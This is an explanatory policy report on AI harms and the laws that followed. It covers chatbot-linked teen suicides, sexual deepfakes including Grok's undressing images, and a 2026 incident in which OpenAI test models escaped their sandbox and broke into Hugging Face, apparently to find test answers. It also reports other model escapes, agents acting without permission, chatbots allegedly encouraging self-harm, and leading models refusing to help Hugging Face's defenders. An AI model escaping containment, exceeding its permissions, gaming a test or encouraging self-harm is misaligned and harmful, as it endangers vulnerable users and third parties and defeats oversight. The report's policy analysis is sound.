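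## Chatbot deaths, sexual deepfakes and the laws that followed

The legislators who wrote the first frontier AI laws could cite test results and forecasts but no victims. Two other harms from AI have identifiable victims. Parents have blamed chatbots for the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16, and students have used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. California enacted a chatbot law less than a year after the first of these parents sued. Congress passed a law on fake sexual images, often called deepfakes, about 19 months after the school cases that prompted it. A Senate committee unanimously approved a federal bill to keep companion chatbots away from children, but the bill has apparently stalled.

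### What the parents allege and the companies answer

In October 2024, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She later told senators that her son "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", according to K-12 Dive. Character.AI expressed sympathy, announced new protections for teenagers, and argued in court that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote.

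In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, and no jury decided her case.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI told reporters that the chat logs were genuine but lacked full context. It also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In a court filing that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that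 he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

The logs make these cases unusually well documented, since they record what the program wrote and when. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

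Among that many people, some would presumably die by suicide whether or not they used a chatbot, so researchers cannot determine how many deaths chatbots caused by counting deaths among users. They would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots. The number is also concerning because even a small fault in how a chatbot responds could affect many vulnerable people.

### The law that passed and the bill that stalled

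California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, seven weeks after the Raines sued. Their case may have made a veto harder, but it did not prompt the bill, which was introduced months earlier.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Their operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

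The original bill also required regular outside audits and restricted reward techniques that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed both provisions. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had lost its audit requirement a few weeks earlier, so having identifiable victims did not save the requirement in SB 243.

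The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots' effects on children, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their products and protected young users. The inquiry gathered information but did not impose rules. A few days after it opened, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee.

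Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, introduced the GUARD Act in October with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

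The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, while parents watched. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports that the vote was 22 to 0 despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Hawley spoke about Setzer's death. Blumenthal thanked the parents and compared AI companies with social media companies that had asked Congress to trust them. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said, in remarks his office published.

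Despite the committee's agreement, Congress had not settled on a law. Civil liberties and privacy groups thought the bill's language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Two days before the committee vote, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced an alternative, The Daily Signal reported. In June, the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a broader package on children's online safety that included parental controls for chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes objections from senators who wanted platforms to have a legal duty to prevent harm, not just a requirement to adopt "reasonable policies".

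A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November, Hawley and other senators were trying to attach a different child safety measure to the annual defence bill. As with recombinant DNA in 1978, members broadly agreed that protections were needed but could not settle on a single bill.

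States moved faster. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that New York's legislature voted unanimously that June to forbid companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

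### Lawsuits under old laws

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so they could sue without waiting for a new statute. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the main allegation, that OpenAI knowingly marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. According to the privacy group EPIC, Florida wants the court to limit the collection of children's data and to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe. EPIC argues that existing consumer protection laws already cover AI.

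Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. OpenAI answered that no system could be perfect, but that its protections for young people were better than those of many other AI products. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry.

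The complaints may also describe an older product. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the alleged incidents might predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. If the protections do work, the earlier lawsuits and publicity may have made ChatGPT safer without any court ruling against OpenAI. OpenAI had another reason to take the states seriously that August, when Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state.

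Character.AI also changed its product before any federal law required it to. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the bankruptcy. Its service has survived so far. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Under the bid, the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

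### Fake nudes at school and on X

In October 2023, teenage girls in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Some of the girls and their parents began campaigning for a law. One Texas family struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, until Senator Cruz's office contacted the company.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

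Digital rights groups warned that people would abuse the removal procedure to censor lawful material, but large technology companies supported the act. It punishes the people who post the pictures and mainly requires platforms to respond to complaints. The GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to check users' ages and would take away their young customers. This difference in the burden on companies probably helps explain why only one of the two bills has become law.

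The act did little to prevent the next scandal. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

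The Take It Down Act was poorly suited to these images. Platforms were not yet required to remove images under the act, and many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, which it may not cover. The act also dealt more with publishing images than with the tools that made them. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and 35 attorneys general soon demanded stronger action from xAI, Bloomberg Government reports.

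That month the Senate also passed a bill letting victims sue over sexual deepfakes, as it had with an earlier version in 2024. But Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the House had still not taken up the bill by November 17, when Paris Hilton and other campaigners were again urging it to act.

The European Union banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban to an amendment already under way to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to the European Commission, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and the ban has applied since December 2.

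### How long did the laws take?

| Harm and when it became widely known | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot deaths: Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | SB 243, signed October 2025 | Just under 12 months |
| Chatbot deaths: Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | GUARD Act, approved by a committee in April 2026 | 18 months to the committee vote; apparently no floor vote after 25 |
| School deepfakes, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, signed May 2025 | About 19 months |
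| Grok images, January 2026 | EU nudification ban, in force July 2026 | Under 7 months, or 11 until it applied |

The two fastest responses had different advantages. EU legislators could add a ban to a bill already in progress, much as Congress added new-drug checks to a pending bill after the poisonings of 1937. Padilla had to write a new bill, but he needed only one state's legislature and governor to agree. Parents and campaigners had also spent years demanding protection from social media, so legislators had a familiar way to explain the problem and groups ready to support a response.

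These times depend a lot on where the count starts. In the spring of 2023, the press reported a Belgian man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Counting from then, SB 243 took about two and a half years. Deepfake pornography has existed since at least 2017, when most of its known victims were famous women, and counting from that year, Congress took more than seven years. Legislators moved faster once the victims were children whose parents could testify. The cases suggest that how quickly legislators act can depend more on who suffers a harm, and who speaks for them, than on when the harm first appears.

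### A spike in searches

Trippenbach and colleagues used worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025 to see what drew the public's attention. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, after news about the Belgian man, Setzer and Raine. The Raine peak was by far the largest, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero at the same time. Events that were important to people in AI policy, such as the Bletchley Park summit, had little visible effect.

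"Near zero" can be misleading here, because Google does not publish the number of searches in these charts. It sets the highest point of any term on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "AI suicide" peaked at 500 of every million searches and that "AI regulation" normally accounted for 2. The second term would score

100 × 2 ÷ 500 = 0.4,

which looks like nothing on a chart. Yet people make billions of Google searches a day, so it would still represent thousands of daily searches. The data can show that interest in regulation rose sharply, but not that nobody was interested before.

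Given the timing, coverage of Raine's death probably caused at least part of the rise. Europe's duties for general-purpose models also began that August, which may have added some searches. The data end too soon to show whether the interest lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues call search patterns volatile and recommend using long-running surveys and records of donations or membership instead.

The history of SB 243 is another reason not to treat searches as a measure of political demand. Setzer's case brought no visible rise in searches for "AI regulation", but it led to the bill through the efforts of his mother and a senator. By the time those searches rose, the bill had passed one chamber and was close to passing the other.

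### Does concern about children lead to wider rules?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people experience AI as part of several connected problems, including jobs, relationships and misinformation, and that pressure over each can add up to a general demand for regulation. They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". Rules first adopted in response to suicides could then help prevent catastrophes.

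They also accept that politicians might stop at age limits, which could calm the public without giving regulators any lasting ability to oversee AI, and that opponents might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, has since warned legislators against "moral panic about chatbots and AI". Ambrose instead recommends transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards for documented harms. Some narrow laws may protect children better than sweeping ones, but they would do little about the dangers of frontier AI.

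So far, the contents of the laws mostly support the pessimistic view. SB 243 requires annual reports to the state and gives people a right to sue, both of which a wider law could use, but it no longer requires audits. Neither the GUARD Act's main provisions nor the Take It Down Act would require independent tests of a model before its release. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are trying to narrow the state rules further with wording that would exempt some of their key products. Even a right to sue may be of little use if a company's terms of use force customers into private arbitration. Mollenkamp quotes the law professor Myriam Gilles, who called such a right "a right in name only" when she spoke to senators investigating the gaming platform Roblox.

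Some politicians connect the two kinds of danger. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the GUARD Act, also sponsor a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But they had proposed a licensing system for powerful AI in September 2023, more than a year before Garcia sued, so their interest in wider rules did not come from concern about chatbots. Congress debated frontier AI again in September 2026 after the industry warned about national security, but no bill had enough support to pass.

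The October lawsuits are a better example of concern spreading. The states accused OpenAI of harming children and, in the same complaints, of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies. Idaho's complaint described "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Attorneys general can combine such different dangers in one complaint because one consumer protection law may cover misleading claims about both. A legislator usually has to persuade colleagues to regulate each danger separately.

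Concern about children has also protected broader AI laws from being overridden. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had turned against a compromise version partly because she thought it would leave children exposed. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government. If enacted, the July moratorium might have blocked SB 53 as well as the chatbot laws.

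Supporters of federal control have since found a way around this obstacle by leaving state child safety laws in place. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding those on child safety. Bills in the House make a similar distinction. The KIDS Act would let states pass stricter protections for children, while a leading bill on frontier AI would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state laws, but would give the federal government strong powers in return.

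These exemptions are better evidence than the narrow laws themselves for the view that narrow laws use up demand for regulation. California passed SB 243, which protects children, and SB 53, which regulates frontier AI, within two weeks, so protecting children did not leave legislators unwilling to regulate frontier AI. But if Congress exempts child safety from its limits on state power, it can satisfy many of the people who defeated the moratorium and still override the states' frontier laws. The EU's amendment similarly banned nudification apps while postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The ban did not cause the delay, which the European Commission had proposed before the Grok scandal, but it may have made the amendment easier to defend.

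## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. People who write about AI risk on internet forums had long argued over whether a warning shot would lead to regulation. Optimists expected AI to cause a small disaster before a large one, and thought the small one would persuade the public and push governments to act, while others expected confusion. No other event has come closer to testing these predictions. Members of Congress introduced two bills within days, but neither had become law by early December, and most participants in focus groups that summer had not heard of the breach.

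### A term that may be circular

If an event does serious damage, people call it a disaster. A warning shot therefore does little damage, which makes it easy to dismiss as a bug that engineers will soon fix. Only the people it alarms will call it a warning, so someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't specified what event would make them worry.

Near misses can even make people more confident. Some see the many nuclear near misses of the Cold War as proof of danger, while others see them as proof that the safeguards worked. Forum writers also recalled how Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny, and the jokes made it harder to take similar behaviour seriously later.

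One writer imagined an AI system killing thousands of intensive care patients. Hospitals would report the deaths separately and blame power cuts or faulty software, and many people would settle on an explanation before investigators found the real one. The writer concluded that the public will recognise the danger only if campaigners explain it in advance. A commenter argued instead that accidents mainly help engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as air crash investigators do.

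Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is persuaded. The Hugging Face breach met all of the definition's conditions except probably one. The definition requires that officials and the public learn of the event together, and officials knew about the breach well before much of the public did.

### What OpenAI's models did

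OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced on July 16 that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

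The known damage was limited. The models reached a production database, and in July it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. But OpenAI had lost control of the models. According to a letter to OpenAI from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the agent spent more than four days on the internet and targeted a second AI company.

Earlier escapes had attracted less attention. In April, according to KQED, Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a closed test system after a researcher challenged it to, and then did more than the challenge required. OpenAI disclosed on July 20, the day before its statement about Hugging Face, that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hugging Face breach was more serious because the models attacked a company that had no part in the test.

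On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute said that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, had twice acted without permission on real outside accounts or services during the institute's tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access.

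KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind and Meta had not reported similar events, but that this didn't mean none had happened. By the end of September, Meta and Google had both confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that several events in succession create opportunities for policy change that a single event does not, so the later incidents gave the breach a better chance of changing policy. They also make the effect of the first breach harder to isolate.

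### Most participants had not heard of it

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk when the breach became public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people turned a dial as they listened to a message to show how they felt about each part. Engagious tested conservative and liberal men and women, first on July 28 and 29 and then on August 13 and 20.

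The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like "conjecture" in July now seemed real to them.

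The breach had been public for a month by the last session, but people heard about it only when a researcher read them a script. The warning shot had not yet reached the public, which supports the forum writers who said that somebody would have to explain it. Senator Kefauver played a similar role in 1962 when he alerted the press to thalidomide, months after doctors in Germany had raised the alarm.

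Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government tests of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis. Because this support already existed, the account of the breach seems to have increased concern more than support. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

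These were focus groups, and Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect. Between rounds, it also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have made the second script more persuasive. Engagious was also looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, so it had a reason to welcome a story that worked. Still, the breach is the most likely explanation for the change among conservatives, who had been unmoved by warnings from company leaders.

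### Polls on both sides of July

A poll taken after the breach can show that the breach changed anyone's mind only if the same pollster had asked the same question before it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has two such series, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has another. YouGov asked in early June and again in October whether AI was advancing too quickly. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) gives the October result.

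| View | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
| Puts AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October |
| Expects AI to do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September |
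| Thinks AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65% in early June 2026 | 71% of registered voters in October |

Support for regulation rose modestly. If Navigator questioned about 1,000 people each time, the 95% margin of error for the change would be

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is probably real. YouGov's rise was about the same size, though a difference in who answered could account for some of it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting harm in daily life hardly moved.

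Salience rose much more, and the timing matters. Navigator found a 4-point increase over the eight months to August and a 10-point increase over the next two months, or

4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 points a month, then 10 ÷ 2 = 5 points a month.

The share of people ranking AI as a priority grew fastest in September and October, when the public had many other reasons to think about AI. If news of the breach had alarmed people directly, much of the jump should have appeared by August. AI also remained far behind inflation (61%) and jobs and the economy (44%). Choosing AI as one of five priorities is easier than putting it in the top two, as only 6% of voters did in The Argument's poll before the breach.

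Around September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to moderate the pace of development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm election campaign. Data centres had also become an issue in major races. Any of these could have made AI more salient even without the Hugging Face breach.

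However, some of these events may have resulted from the breach. Amodei made his appeal after a summer of incidents, including several with his own company's models, and those incidents gave Democrats a better line of attack. If so, the breach influenced voters partly through the campaign, and treating the campaign only as a rival explanation would understate the breach's effect. Job fears are a clearer rival explanation, because Quinnipiac's polls showed them growing well before July.

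The autumn polls show that people closely connect these worries. In an AP-NORC survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters his main concern was losing his job to driverless trucks, then brought up the *Terminator* films.

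Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov found only 43% in June 2025, but it had asked about AI ending the human race, which is harder to agree with than a possible threat. When Quinnipiac asked people which danger concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents, even after the summer's incidents.

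The wording of a question could change the results by more than any of the measured trends. Quinnipiac found that 77% of adults wanted companies to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated". About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had found 55% with a question that did not mention safety. Differences in samples and methods may explain some of the gap, but people are more willing to support a pause when the question includes a reason for it.

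### The law already in force

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could use its existing powers to order changes at nuclear plants. No American agency had comparable authority over how companies test AI. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for about two weeks. But export controls can restrict a product's release without giving officials authority over a company's internal experiments.

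California's SB 53 required developers to report some incidents, but KQED concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report this one. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law excludes evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI might have had to defend its use of that exclusion, since it had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI would have had to tell only the state, not the public. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but thought there was more work to do.

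The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face detected it and chose to announce it. If the models had attacked a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, people outside OpenAI might never have heard of it. A near miss may therefore serve as a public warning only if lawmakers have already required companies to disclose such incidents.

### Two bills that came before the breach

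Congress appears to have reacted very quickly. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. On the same day, six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covers both bills alongside the breach, and Lieu promoted his bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue".

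But legislators had prepared both bills earlier. A draft of the shutdown bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The audit requirement goes back at least to June 4, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broader AI law. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, lists mandatory outside audits among the draft's provisions. Before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had also proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models.

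The security agencies had been worried since April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, which could find weaknesses in much widely used software. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself but came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers. In Kingdon's terms, proposals already existed in the policy stream, and the breach drew attention to the problem they were meant to solve. The breach may have affected when the sponsors introduced their bills and how they described them, but it had little effect on the bills' contents.

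| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Companies must be able to stop or shut down their systems | Large developers must publish a safety plan and have an outside audit every year |
| Emergency power | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident | The Commerce Department can restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
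| Maximum civil penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| House committee holding the bill | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach. It defines a covered incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a test. Its sponsors could argue that the breach would still count, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left that environment. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exclude a company's newest model, although the department would have to update the definitions each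 year.

The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The biggest developers would need a licensed outside organisation with access to unredacted records to assess their safety measures continually. Fines would accumulate daily, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

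On September 15, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported a federal requirement for outside assessments. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, which also required audits. The breach probably made opposition harder to defend, but companies also wanted a provision in the bill, as introduced, that would prevent states from imposing their own new requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks.

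That provision is now a main point of dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan proposed a revision on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new bill text has followed. Lieu accepts federal standards that set a minimum but opposes any that would stop states from going further. Congress had a similar argument over recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

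At the end of November, both bills were still in committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his in the remaining weeks of the session. If either bill doesn't pass in that time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Other legislators responded to the breach by asking for information. On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and called for hearings. They asked how many times in the past year an internal model had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Congress would need such figures to judge whether the breach was a rare accident. A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members, but the FRONTIER Act would require some of this reporting.

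### Was OpenAI advertising its models?

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks the breach pushed legislators toward the wrong remedy. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three interpretations that appeared within days. Enthusiasts admired how capable the models were. People worried about extinction saw the same capability as proof of the danger. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI for switching off its safeguards and building a poor test environment. The forum writers had expected this kind of disagreement over what an event meant.

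Klonick takes the third view. OpenAI's apology described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, and she argues that it "doubles as an advertisement". She doesn't accuse the company of staging the breach, but she thinks legislators who accept its account may see an overpowering machine as the main problem and require a kill switch. She would rather they required incident reports and outside audits of test procedures, and imposed liability for harm to other companies. She also warns that a poor rule can be very hard to replace once companies have organised themselves around it.

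Her criticism applies much better to the AI Kill Switch Act than to the FRONTIER Act, which contains several of the measures she recommends. She also draws too sharp a contrast between powerful models and careless companies. OpenAI's mistakes made the escape possible, but less capable models would not have exploited them, and the same mistakes are likely to have worse consequences as models improve. The later disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and Google make it harder to attribute the problem to one company's poor engineering, and they support her case for regulating how companies run their tests.

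*Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously, but argued in September that existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient. He has not called for a new regulator, and in July he told Kahn and Forlini that restrictions on American models could hinder defenders. During the attack, Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for analysis because the leading American ones kept refusing to help.

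Delangue's opinion deserves some weight because his company was the victim, but he also has a commercial interest in the question. His platform distributes freely available models, which governments might restrict after such an attack. Existing law forbids breaking into computers, and a hacked company can sue. But liability under the main federal hacking law depends heavily on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Existing laws also deal mainly with damage already done, and they do not require a company to disclose its model's escape if it hurt no one.

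The victim's attitude may help explain why the public took so little notice of the breach. Hugging Face is a technology company, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI's team. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, by contrast, told Congress about the deaths of their sons. Campaigners could still use the breach as evidence, as Engagious did, but they had no bereaved parent to testify about it before a Senate committee.

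### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal safety controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making the framework binding.

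The White House Accord at first contained no deadlines, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The standards are due by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

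This is a considerable change for an administration that came into office wanting to remove AI rules, though its position had begun to shift before the breach. In early June, after Mythos alarmed security officials, Trump signed an order that invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release but ruled out any mandatory licence. The accord is also voluntary, but it asks companies to accept outside checks on their own safety work. The summer's incidents are a plausible reason for that addition, since several happened inside the companies' own tests, although Amodei's appeal and the approaching election also gave Trump reasons to act.

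Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license and oversee the organisations that assess the largest developers. The difference matters to the public. In Navigator's October survey, 48% of Americans put independent experts among the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, compared with 21% for AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

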